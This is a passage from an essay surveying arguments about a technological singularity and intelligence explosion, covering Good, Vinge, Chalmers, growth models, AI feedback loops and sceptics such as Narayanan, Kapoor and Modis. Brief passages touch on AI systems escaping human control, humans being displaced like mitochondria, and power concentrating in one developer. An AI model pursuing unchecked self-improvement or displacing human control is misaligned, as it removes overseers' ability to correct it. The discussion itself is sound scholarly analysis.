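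The weak point in this argument is that people who remained unenhanced would not speed up. Hanson imagines as much change in the next 300 years as in the last 100,000. An eighty-year life would then span about 27,000 years of change at the past rate, and an unenhanced person would end it among beings a thousand or so generations ahead. Hanson anticipates this objection, asking whether conflict would become unmanageable if a few people from each generation had their brains preserved and were revived over the next thousand generations. He plainly thinks it would not. He may be right about society as a whole, but the revived people would still have to live on whatever terms their distant descendants offered. Overlapping generations would give them some protection only if each generation passed on the habit of keeping promises to the one before it.

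### From cultural technology to societies of agents

In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans applied the cultural view to the language models that had appeared since the symposium. They described large models as a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated, comparable to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and argued that people should not see the models primarily as intelligent agents. Shalizi, a statistician, had suggested in 2010 that the singularity had already happened, in the industrial revolution.

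A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a product into a number that a stranger can act on, though it loses most of the detail. A language model similarly condenses a huge body of writing into something that people who have read little of it can consult. On this account, AI could change society as much as printing did without adding any new agent to history or altering the cause of change. The account is more convincing for a model that answers questions than for systems that carry out long tasks, start copies of themselves and divide the work among them.

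Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*, expect the next explosion to be plural and social, as they think earlier ones were. They reject the idea of the singularity as a single mind that lifts itself to godlike intelligence. Primate intelligence, they say, grew with the size of social groups, and language then let knowledge build up without each person having to rediscover it. Writing, law and bureaucracy later turned social intelligence into institutions that outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economic system he served, and in this sense the system was more intelligent than he was.

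The essay presents AI as the next step in the series, because developers train language models on the accumulated record of human communication. Evans and colleagues expect people and AI agents to work together in changing combinations, with one person directing many agents or one agent serving many people. They compare the growth of this combined intelligence to that of a city. They also want AI safety work to shift towards institutions. A courtroom functions because everyone knows what a judge and a jury do, whoever fills the roles. They think billions of agents will need similar roles and rules, with some AI systems checking others.

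*AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, August 2026) reported that top figures in AI believed the singularity had arrived, in the sense that machines were beginning to accelerate their own evolution. Evans and colleagues also write that the explosion is "already here", but they see it in society at large, including how people now work with machines.

### Debate inside a single model

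Evans and Agüera y Arcas draw some of their evidence from an experiment they helped carry out. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. They gave 8,262 problems to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary language models, including a close relative of each. Another AI model then searched the working for signs of conversation, such as questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint, and clashes between viewpoints. Its counts agreed reasonably well with a human rater's.

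The reasoning models' step-by-step working read much more like a discussion, even after the team adjusted for its greater length. DeepSeek-R1's working was 35 percentage points more likely than that of a related model to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of viewpoint. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points.

To test whether this helps, the team found a pattern of internal activity in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 that goes with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", in conversation. They strengthened or suppressed this pattern while the model worked on 1,024 puzzles, in which the goal is to reach a target number by combining a few given numbers with simple arithmetic.

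In a separate experiment, they trained two small models on worked solutions written either as dialogues between several characters or as monologues. The models then practised the number puzzles and were rewarded only for correct answers and proper formatting.

| Experiment | Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise pattern | Suppressed | 23.8% |
| | Unchanged | 27.1% |
| | Strengthened | 54.8% |
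| Qwen-2.5-3B after 40 training steps | Dialogue first | about 38% |
| | Monologue first | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B after 150 training steps | Dialogue first | 40% |
| | Monologue first | about 18% |

Training on dialogues was not essential. A copy of the Qwen model without it went from almost no correct answers to about 58 per cent in 250 training steps, and eventually caught up with the copy that had started on dialogues. As it improved, its reasoning included more questions and more conflicts between viewpoints, although the training did not reward either. Attempts to reconcile the conflicting viewpoints hardly increased.

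Evans and colleagues claim that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems. Kim and colleagues write more cautiously that it "might not be epiphenomenal", meaning that it may be more than a by-product. Strengthening the surprise pattern did improve results, but this was shown in just one small model on one kind of puzzle. It also made the model check its results nearly six more times per problem. A simpler explanation is that words such as "Oh!" or "Wait" prompt another look at the answer. In the team's statistical breakdown, checking and similar habits account for only about a fifth of the gain, but this does not show that the rest is social.

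It is also unclear whether the voices in a model's written reasoning count as a society, because they all come from the same network, whereas members of a human group bring knowledge that the others lack. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

The Qwen result matters for Heylighen's claim about closed systems. The model had already learned from human writing, but it improved during practice without any new text from people, because arithmetic provided an independent check on its answers. A machine can evidently improve alone for a time where its answers are easy to check in this way. Heylighen's argument is stronger where only an experiment or human judgement can show which of two answers is better.

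### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

The biologists Rainey and Hochberg (2025) take the comparison with evolution more literally. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, they ask whether growing dependence between people and AI could produce a new kind of living unit. Such units have formed before, when genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed multicellular organisms, and some insects formed colonies. Each time, things that had reproduced separately became parts of a larger whole that natural selection could act on.

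Mutual dependence isn't enough for such a transition. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, explains that the combination of human and AI would itself have to vary, reproduce and pass on its traits. Current language models don't meet this condition. They persist and improve as developers retrain them, and they may change which people thrive, but they do not form human–AI pairs that descend from earlier pairs.

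Rainey describes two routes by which such families could arise. AI systems might begin to copy themselves and evolve, then form partnerships with people, as separate microbes once did with each other. Or parents might pass their AI to their children. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already argued that the second route needs only the simple rule that each child receives a device carrying algorithms copied from the parents' devices.

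Firms compete but do not normally reproduce. If a firm's routines and accumulated knowledge were stored in an AI system, however, someone could copy that system to a new place and recruit staff around it. The new firm would inherit the old one's character, and competition would favour the firms that copied themselves most reliably.

Even a complete transition of this kind might not amount to a singularity. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that a human–AI combination could become a unit of evolution but would need further organisation to be a single thinking thing.

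### Does the pattern carry over to machines?

Evans and colleagues forecast that if AI follows the path of earlier transitions, the next step in intelligence will be plural, social and closely tied to humans. Their precedents include both biological transitions and cultural advances such as writing, which Rainey's criterion separates. He says language, tools and cultural practices changed the course of human evolution without creating a new individual. By contrast, *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a collection of papers, describes a model in which a closed human group and its culture already formed a higher-level unit more than half a million years ago. It also notes that such claims are hard to assess from the inside. If experts can't agree on which past events were transitions, those events are weak evidence about the next one.

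The inference also depends on why earlier advances were social. Human brains grew slowly, and nobody could copy a skilled mind, so the quickest way to achieve more was to connect people. Engineers, however, can enlarge, copy and alter an AI model. For the pattern to continue, groups would need some lasting advantage over a single system with the same total resources. They might have one if useful knowledge is too scattered for any one system to gather, or if people and machines are poor at spotting their own mistakes and need independent critics. The work by Kim and colleagues gives the second idea some support, since argument appears to improve reasoning, but it also suggests that a single network can supply some of the criticism itself.

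A future of many interacting minds need not include people. Thousands of AI systems that taught and criticised one another would be as social as the argument requires, and Evans and colleagues themselves expect most of the minds involved to be non-biological. The Sumerian accounts needed human scribes because nothing else could keep them. Rainey compares the rise of AI to the origin of complex cells, in which one microbe gave rise to the nucleus, the cell's control centre, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. He warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and that having created AI would not protect them.

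Continuity of agents therefore depends on whether people go on contributing something that machines can't. Researchers could test this as AI improves by comparing mixed groups of people and machines with machine-only groups. If the mixed groups kept producing better work, that would be good evidence for Evans and colleagues' forecast. If adding people only slowed the work down, the next intelligence explosion might still be social, but it would no longer depend on people.

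## The case that machine intelligence makes a break

The argument for a break begins with a machine that doesn't need human designers. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

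I. J. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Several later writers, including Chalmers, quote the passage without this condition.

Good also answered an economic objection. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because it was easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomic, but he thought that if engineers could build one, they could probably make it ultraintelligent for twice the money. He gave no argument for this figure, which would be right only if the step from human level to far beyond it were small.

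Good's premises lead to a series of machines, each better than the last. The premises don't specify how much better each machine is or how long it takes to build, and a series of small, slow steps would hardly be an intelligence explosion. Much of the later work on his argument tries to fill this gap.

### Vinge's four routes

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that any intelligence above the human level would have the same effect, whether or not it was a machine. He named four ways technology might produce one. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

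Three of these routes depend on computer hardware, and Vinge based his forecast on its steady improvement, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He too relied on a smooth trend, but only to estimate when the technology would arrive. He attributed the break to greater-than-human intelligence, which he called the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

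Vinge explained why intelligence matters so much by comparing people with other animals. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try each variation out in the world. People can simulate the results of an action in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from us as radically as we differ from the lower animals.

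Vinge wrote that our models fail at the singularity and that he could offer only analogies for what came next. This seems to be because every forecast of human affairs draws on a past in which the most capable actors were human. He described a "weakly" superhuman mind as a human-like mind running faster. We can reason about such a mind to some extent, because we know what people do when they have more time. A "strongly" superhuman mind differs in kind. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life, and he thought people might be as limited compared with a strongly superhuman mind as dogs are compared with people.

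We might be able to foresee what a superhuman mind would achieve without foreseeing the steps it would take. Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't predict its moves but could predict that it would win. To make a similar prediction about a superhuman mind, we would need to know its aims, and past experience is a poor guide to those.

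Vinge also described what he expected if the singularity never came. Computer hardware would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The result would look like a golden age but would also be the end of progress. Kurzweil also thinks progress must slow unless machines take over the work, but he expects the takeover to keep progress on its existing curve, whereas Vinge expected much faster change.

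Vinge was closer to Kurzweil on the continuity of agents than his talk of the end of the human era suggests. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than creating pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. The best outcome he could imagine was for people to become their own successors. He wrote that the world after the singularity would fit a "larger tradition of change and cooperation", perhaps older than life. Chalmers doubts that amplification can go very far, because biological tissue limits speed and brain architecture may limit thought. He expects enhancement that keeps a biological core to be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion.

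### The producer of technology becomes a product

Yudkowsky argues that the cause of change would be new, because an AI could improve the intelligence that produces technology. All the technology in recorded history has come from brains of about 1,250 cubic centimetres, wired in essentially the same way. Farming, science and computers each made later discoveries easier, so progress compounded. But people could not use that progress to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better basic algorithms for thinking. An AI could use its gains to improve itself in these ways.

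Only the brain's design stayed fixed. The number of brains grew, and so did the knowledge and tools available to each, which is the feedback that defenders of cumulative culture stress. They could add that human abilities grew enormously while brains hardly changed, so the design of the individual mind may not matter most. How much of the human advantage comes from brains and how much from culture is a separate dispute. The narrower claim about cause, that until now no inventor has been able to redesign the brain, is hard to deny.

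Yudkowsky thinks this kind of break has happened before. A mutation that gives a 3 per cent advantage needs about 768 generations to spread through a sexually reproducing population of 100,000, while a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. He argues that a graph of the complex order created per unit of time would show two jumps, at the origin of life and at the arrival of human intelligence. Kurzweil also treats these events as precedents for the singularity, but he puts them on a single smooth line.

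Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why his chart of computing power followed the same trend up to the point where $1,000 bought a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky objected that the rate of improvement must depend on the engineers. If human researchers double computing speed in 18 months, researchers who run on those computers should need 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the second and 4.5 for the third. If the times kept halving, they would add up to 36 months, at which point speed would be infinite.

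One can accept the point behind that figure without believing the figure itself. Kurzweil suggested that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as machines got better at improving them. That would preserve his curve, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the difficulty began to rise so steeply just when machines took over the research. Yudkowsky's naive calculation errs the other way by assuming that faster thought speeds up everything in chip research, including running experiments and building factories.

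### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers recast Good's argument in 2010 so that a sceptic would have to say which step was wrong. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. His three premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
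3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

If all three premises are true, there will be AI++ before too long. Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", things that stop intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument does not by itself predict a sudden event.

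Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so intelligent designers should be able to produce it much faster. He gave the second argument a smaller role in his later reply to critics, because human intelligence may have evolved only through extraordinary luck. Anyone able to ask how likely it was to evolve would still live where that luck occurred.

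The second premise depends on AI being built by a method that designers can extend. A more accurate emulation of a brain isn't more intelligent than the brain it copies, so emulation alone leads no further than the human level. But if AI comes from machine learning, researchers can probably improve the learning algorithm and train the system for longer. Chalmers thought that brain emulations, if they came first, would help people find a method they could extend.

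His argument for the third premise starts with the margin by which the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator. If each system can create another that is better by at least the same margin, the series eventually reaches AI++. This depends on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis need not hold forever, since intelligence that grows by 10 per cent each generation increases a hundredfold in 49 generations.

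Defeaters can be situational, such as a war or a shortage of resources, or motivational, if people or machines either choose not to build successors or stop others from building them. Chalmers considered the motivational kind the most likely obstacle. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to prevent AI+, they agreed that it would not, because holding back would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

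### The objection from shrinking gains

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of improvements can go on forever without ever passing a limit. If the first generation brings a 10 per cent gain, the next 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level. Heylighen makes a similar point with repeated square roots.

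Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this series out, since each new system must be more intelligent than its creator by at least a fixed margin. That answers the objection logically, but a sceptic can still ask why such a successor should always be possible. McDermott asked this too, arguing that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that more intelligent systems would invent new methods rather than extend one forever. He also thought that speed and numbers could make up for small gains in intelligence. A system that did in one second what hundreds of scientists did in the five years of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, would be far beyond us even if none of its thoughts were deeper than a human's.

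Chalmers offers little positive evidence for proportionality. He notes that the mathematician Alan Turing had only modestly greater design ability than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. But Turing worked from generations of mathematics and engineering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of his intelligence. Chalmers admits that his whole argument may depend on the proportionality thesis and that he has no conclusive case for it.

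A teacher at a discussion in Berkeley offered a parody of Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teachers also teach teachers, a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects that to happen. Chalmers suggests that the brain's limited capacity may make returns to teaching diminish, and a defender of Good can reply that machines that design machines escape those limits. The parody shows that the form of Good's argument is not enough to establish an intelligence explosion, because the conclusion depends on whether returns to machine design diminish.

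### How strong the feedback has to be

A simple model makes the dependence on returns exact. Let *I* be the intelligence of the systems that do AI research, and suppose that

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*^*k*

Here *c* sets the overall speed and *k* measures how strongly intelligence feeds back into its own growth. The equation has the same form as Sandberg's equation for knowledge. Starting from *I* = 1, its solutions are:

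- for *k* below 1, *I* = [1 + (1 − *k*)*ct*]^(1/(1 − *k*))
- for *k* equal to 1, *I* = *e*^(*ct*)
- for *k* above 1, *I* = [1 − (*k* − 1)*ct*]^(−1/(*k* − 1)), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1/[(*k* − 1)*c*]

Each doubling of *I* takes 2^(1 − *k*) times as long as the one before. The table shows the effect when the first doubling takes a year.

| Exponent *k* | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth | All ten together |
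|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 272 months | about 75 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

For *k* below 1, growth becomes less and less explosive but never stops, and *I* has no ceiling. McDermott's series therefore does not match any fixed *k*. Intelligence would have a ceiling only if the feedback weakened as intelligence rose.

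Chalmers's proportionality thesis gives *k* = 1 if every generation takes the same time. Intelligence then grows like savings at compound interest, without limit but without a sudden jump. Faster growth requires larger gains or shorter generations. Chalmers calls the shortening of generations a speed explosion and treats it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion. In his example, each machine takes two years of its own time to build a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast. In calendar time the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many would fit into four years if the laws of physics allowed it.

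The value of *k* also depends on how we measure intelligence. If *I* grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so the same progress looks explosive on one scale and steady on the other. Yudkowsky notes that exponentially more computing power gives a chess program roughly linear gains in rating. A fixed gap in rating means the same chance of winning at any level of play, so these linear gains need not mean sharply diminishing returns. Chalmers accepts that his argument works on some scales and fails on others, and requires one that fits our ordinary idea of intelligence. In the model, if *I* becomes infinite at a finite date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date, so the result holds on both scales.

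### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

Yudkowsky proposed treating the strength of the feedback as a problem in economics, asking how much further improvement an AI gets by investing its gains in improving itself. He illustrated why this strength matters with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. Because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late, the reaction rate doubled only every two minutes, and the team shut the reactor down safely after 28 minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had multiplied by the same factor, the rate would have doubled every tenth of a second.

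Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI. In an intelligence "fizzle", exponentially greater effort brings only linear gains, and self-improvement soon dwindles. In "combustion", a view he attributes roughly to Hanson, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, with no single system contributing much. In an "explosion", a machine reinvests its gains so quickly that it needn't wait for new chip factories. He favours the last, but presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

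The evidence he collected is mixed. The chess program Deep Rybka 3 reached a rating of about 3,200 with a fifth of the computing power that Deep Blue used to reach about 2,700, so better software can achieve a great deal on weaker hardware. Across science, the number of papers has grown exponentially, but he suspects that annual progress in many fields has stayed about the same. He warns against choosing one of these trends as the model for AI, because each describes a different kind of investment.

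### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, divide the feedback into three loops. In the first, AI improves AI software, including training methods and data. In the second, AI designs better chips. In the third, AI and robots build more chips, which means running everything from mines to factories. The three researchers expect AI to automate these kinds of work in that order.

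The delays in each loop resemble the late neutrons in Fermi's reactor. The table gives their estimates, which they call very rough. "Effective compute" is computing power adjusted for improvements in software.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone speeds up | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | 50% | trillionfold |
| Chip technology | many months to produce new chips | 65% | millionfold |
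| Chip production | years to build factories | 80% | hundred-thousandfold using energy captured on Earth |

They put the chance of accelerating progress at about 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and about 90 per cent for all three loops. These estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

Each loop speeds up only if doubling its input more than doubles its output. The next doubling of input then takes less time because it can draw on more than twice the output. Suppose each doubling of accumulated research brings *r* doublings in software quality, and AI systems do research at a rate proportional to that quality. Accumulated research *R* then follows d*R*/d*t* = *aR*^*r*, where *a* is a constant and *r* plays the same role as *k* in the growth equation.

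For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for *r*, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling of research takes 13 per cent less time than the last. At 0.4, each doubling takes about 50 per cent more time, and at 3.6 it takes a sixth as long. Because the range runs from a clear slowdown to an explosive acceleration, even odds are a fair summary of the uncertainty.

In chip technology, historical data suggest that each doubling of research input produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. This is consistent with the eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of chip research between 1971 and 2014. Chips went through about 21 doublings in that period, one every two years. Keeping up that pace required about eighteen times as much research effort, which is just over four doublings, or one for every five doublings of output. Progress stayed exponential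 because people increased research effort at a steady rate. If better chips had increased it automatically, the same returns would have produced acceleration. Davidson and colleagues expect returns to be lower for intellectual work alone, since past input also included equipment and experiments, and lower still as chips approach physical limits.

Chip production starts almost exactly at the dividing line between steady exponential growth and accelerating growth. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which keeps the growth rate constant. Any improvement in the robots' design then makes the growth rate rise, unless the difficulty of extracting raw materials rises faster than technology can compensate.

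### What the view predicts

If machine intelligence is the cause, AI should speed up first and other fields should follow. In Chalmers's analysis, most abilities people care about, such as curing disease, don't directly improve themselves, so they can explode only if they depend on an ability that does, such as programming. Broad acceleration, by contrast, allows many technologies to speed up together, each helping the others.

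The two views can put events in opposite orders. Kurzweil expected tiny robots to scan the brain from inside and supply the software for human-level AI, so advanced nanotechnology would come before that AI. In Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, an AI first improves itself on existing computers and then works out how to build molecular machines. Rapid progress in biology or nanotechnology before AI contributed much to them would favour Kurzweil's account. If those fields sped up only after AI had taken over much of their research, that would strengthen the case for a break.

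The pace of change should also come to depend on how fast machines think rather than how fast humans do. Kurzweil's law measures doublings in calendar years, even after machines do the work. Yudkowsky thinks the natural unit is the researcher's own working time. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He calculates that minds a million times faster than ours would live through the roughly 2,400 years between Socrates's birth and Turing's death in about 21 hours. Only work done inside a mind or a computer would speed up this much, so other inputs could still limit the overall pace.

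Power and progress may also concentrate in one place. Davidson and colleagues think a software explosion could put one country or even one company far ahead, because it needs only existing chips and good algorithms. They think this is most likely to happen in the United States, which has most AI computing power and most leading developers. If progress also required better chips, firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share the influence. An explosion that required more factories would involve many more countries and could spread power widely.

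### A new cause without a sudden change

The claim that AI causes the change does not require the change to be sudden. If machines took over research and each doubling of research input brought less than a doubling of output, progress might jump at the handover and then slow down. The change would then have a new cause without leading to runaway progress.

Estimates of the speed vary widely among people who agree about the cause. Vinge thought the post-human era might begin within a month or two of the first superhuman intelligence, or even a day or two. Chalmers allowed decades for each step. Davidson and colleagues think AI is very unlikely to go from human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days, because training a new model takes about three months and computing power is limited. They think the transition from human-driven to AI-driven progress could take anywhere from months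 to decades.

In one scenario that some researchers consider fairly plausible, improvements in software and chip design are not enough to accelerate progress by themselves. Progress speeds up only once AI and robots are also building chip factories, starting from about its 2020–2024 pace. Progress could therefore stay on trend for years after machines replaced people as its cause.

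## The case that change continues without a singularity

Many people who doubt that a singularity is coming agree that technology has transformed human life and will continue to do so. They dispute that an even greater break is coming soon. One of them thinks that break happened more than a century ago.

### A singularity that ended in 1918

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, Shalizi (2010) argued that the singularity was the industrial revolution and was over by the close of 1918. He found all the features people expect of a future singularity in the long nineteenth century. Technology grew exponentially, yet even geniuses could not predict where it would go. Human life changed so deeply that people were disoriented. Age-old limits of space and time disappeared (through railways and telegraphs, for example), and people embraced fusion with machines. Markets and bureaucracies grew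 into vast information-processing systems, with no regard for the people who kept them running, and kept drawing in more of the world.

Shalizi called his idea that the singularity has already happened a "semi-crank pet notion", but *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, by the economist DeLong (2013), supported it with economic history. Before about 1800, the economy at the end of a century looked much as it had at the start, so historians could treat it as background. Since then, changes in how people make and use things have driven events within a single century. DeLong thinks the process continued after 1918. By his estimate, at least a quarter of the people alive in 2013 still lived much as their pre-industrial ancestors had, and he expected their escape from that condition to take up much of the next two centuries.

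Shalizi's criteria cover acceleration and discontinuity, the two features that Eden and colleagues required, and they also fit the remark that Ulam reported. But they leave out greater-than-human intelligence, which mattered most to Good and Vinge. Shalizi himself writes that markets and bureaucracies "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". A market is arguably more intelligent than any of its traders, in the sense that it solves problems none of them could, but it runs on human brains and can't give itself better ones. Good's machine designs its own successor, a step with no counterpart in the industrial revolution.

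A past singularity is also weak evidence against a future one, because if human affairs broke with their past once, they could do so again. People still made the decisions after the industrial revolution, at least formally, because the new systems could not run without them, but intelligent machines might remove that protection.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, says that history offers no true singularity, because societies eventually absorbed every upheaval, from the printing press to nuclear weapons, through new norms and institutions. He thinks AI will probably follow this pattern in its typical effects but could break it in extreme cases. He proposes five tests: whether simple scaling models still predict how well AI systems perform; whether the systems improve their own training without human oversight; whether audits and incident reports reduce harm; whether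 computing power, energy and data still limit progress; and whether labour markets, schools and courts adapt within years. The first two tests could easily give opposite results, because performance could stay on the predicted trend even if AI systems began to drive it by improving their own training.

### Invention, application and diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world as earlier technologies did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they count even electricity and the internet as "normal", so a normal technology can still have large effects. They reject both utopian and dystopian visions of AI, which they say tend to treat it as "akin to a separate species".

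*AI as Normal Technology* bases its forecast on separating stages that each take their own time. Invention produces methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion is the spread of those products. In his slides, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption, when some people start using the new tools, for example to make simple apps for themselves, and later adaptation, when people and organisations change how they live and work.

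Rapid progress in methods is therefore weak evidence about the other stages. A model can pass a professional exam without being much use in the profession, since exams test only some of what the job involves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind capability in fields where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations, institutions and regulators can only change so fast. When factories adopted electricity, for example, an owner who replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came a generation or more later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the whole building.

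In a May 2025 post, "AGI is not a milestone", Narayanan and Kapoor deny that any threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts, though critics often answer that everything will change once AI reaches the human level. They also consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and they describe a future in which humans and advanced AI divide the work. So they expect continuity in all three senses, with old causes producing familiar rates of change and people remaining in control.

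The blogger oliviahelens, in the 2026 reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but that would not make the essay wrong. A better answer is that an intelligence explosion needs only one early adopter, the AI industry itself. AI developers face few of the barriers that slow a hospital. They already work in software, can often check a result within hours, and need little outside permission to use a new tool. If the software loop that Davidson and colleagues describe works, AI could advance enormously while hospitals were still adapting to models from several years earlier.

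The comparison with electricity is also limited because people had to redesign factories around electric motors, whereas a capable AI system could do much of the work of adaptation itself, such as rewriting old software and training staff. Harmful uses of AI might not require institutions to adapt.

Narayanan and Kapoor could still reply that a superb model in a laboratory is only an invention, and that courts and patients will take time to trust it whoever does the paperwork. This is a good reason to expect slow effects in medicine or law, but it does not show that AI research will be slow too.

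### How a list of events becomes a curve

Other sceptics accept that history has accelerated but think the acceleration is ending. They rely largely on the kind of milestone list that Kurzweil used to argue for a singularity. The forecaster Theodore Modis supplied much of this evidence.

Modis began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics said that his choice could be biased, so for *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) he collected 302 dates from thirteen lists, whose sources included Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. He sorted the dates into time intervals that grow longer further back, and found that the dates formed clusters. These gave him 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

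A list of dates has no vertical axis, so anyone who plots one has to supply it. Kurzweil used the time to the next event. Modis wanted to measure complexity, and defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all the milestones in his final set were about equally important. If *I* is that shared importance and Δ*T* the gap to the next milestone, the complexity added is

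Δ*C* = *I* / Δ*T*

In Modis's formula, a milestone followed by fifty quiet years adds twice as much complexity as one followed by a hundred. Nobody measured complexity separately, so his curve really shows how often major events occur. The formula gives no value for the latest milestone until the next one occurs.

### Why Modis expects a slowdown

Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to these values, and preferred the logistic. He argued that complexity leads to more complexity, but that a network with too many connections becomes less able to adapt. Growth of this sort follows an S-curve, so the amount added at each step rises to a peak and then falls, forming a bell-shaped curve.

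He plotted complexity against each milestone's number in the sequence, because a single time axis can't usefully show both billions of years and decades. On his exponential fit, each gap between milestones is about 47 per cent of the one before. The next gaps would be 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and the infinite series of gaps would add up to only about 25 years. Complexity that grows exponentially with milestone number would therefore become infinite at a finite date. On the logistic fit, the gaps shrink until the middle of the curve and then lengthen.

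The 2002 data gave the logistic curve a confidence level of 70 per cent and the exponential 30 per cent, so they excluded neither. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, which grew out of a 2021 lecture, notes that the two curves fit about equally well except at the most recent point, which the exponential puts too high. Their forecasts, however, are very different:

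| Milestone after the internet (1995) | Logistic date | Exponential date |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2033 | 2009 |
| Second | 2078 | 2015 |
| Third | 2146 | 2018 |
| Fourth | 2270 | 2020 |
| Fifth | 2515 | 2021 |

In a 2020 update of the original paper, Modis suggested that the milestone due in 2033 might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. He took the absence of any new milestone since 1995 as a sign that the idea of a singularity was unnecessary.

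In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) changed his list of milestones, counting the emergence of AI in 2023 as one comparable to the internet. His logistic curve had placed this milestone ten years later. The exponential forecast did much worse, since it placed the milestone fourteen years too early and required four more by 2023.

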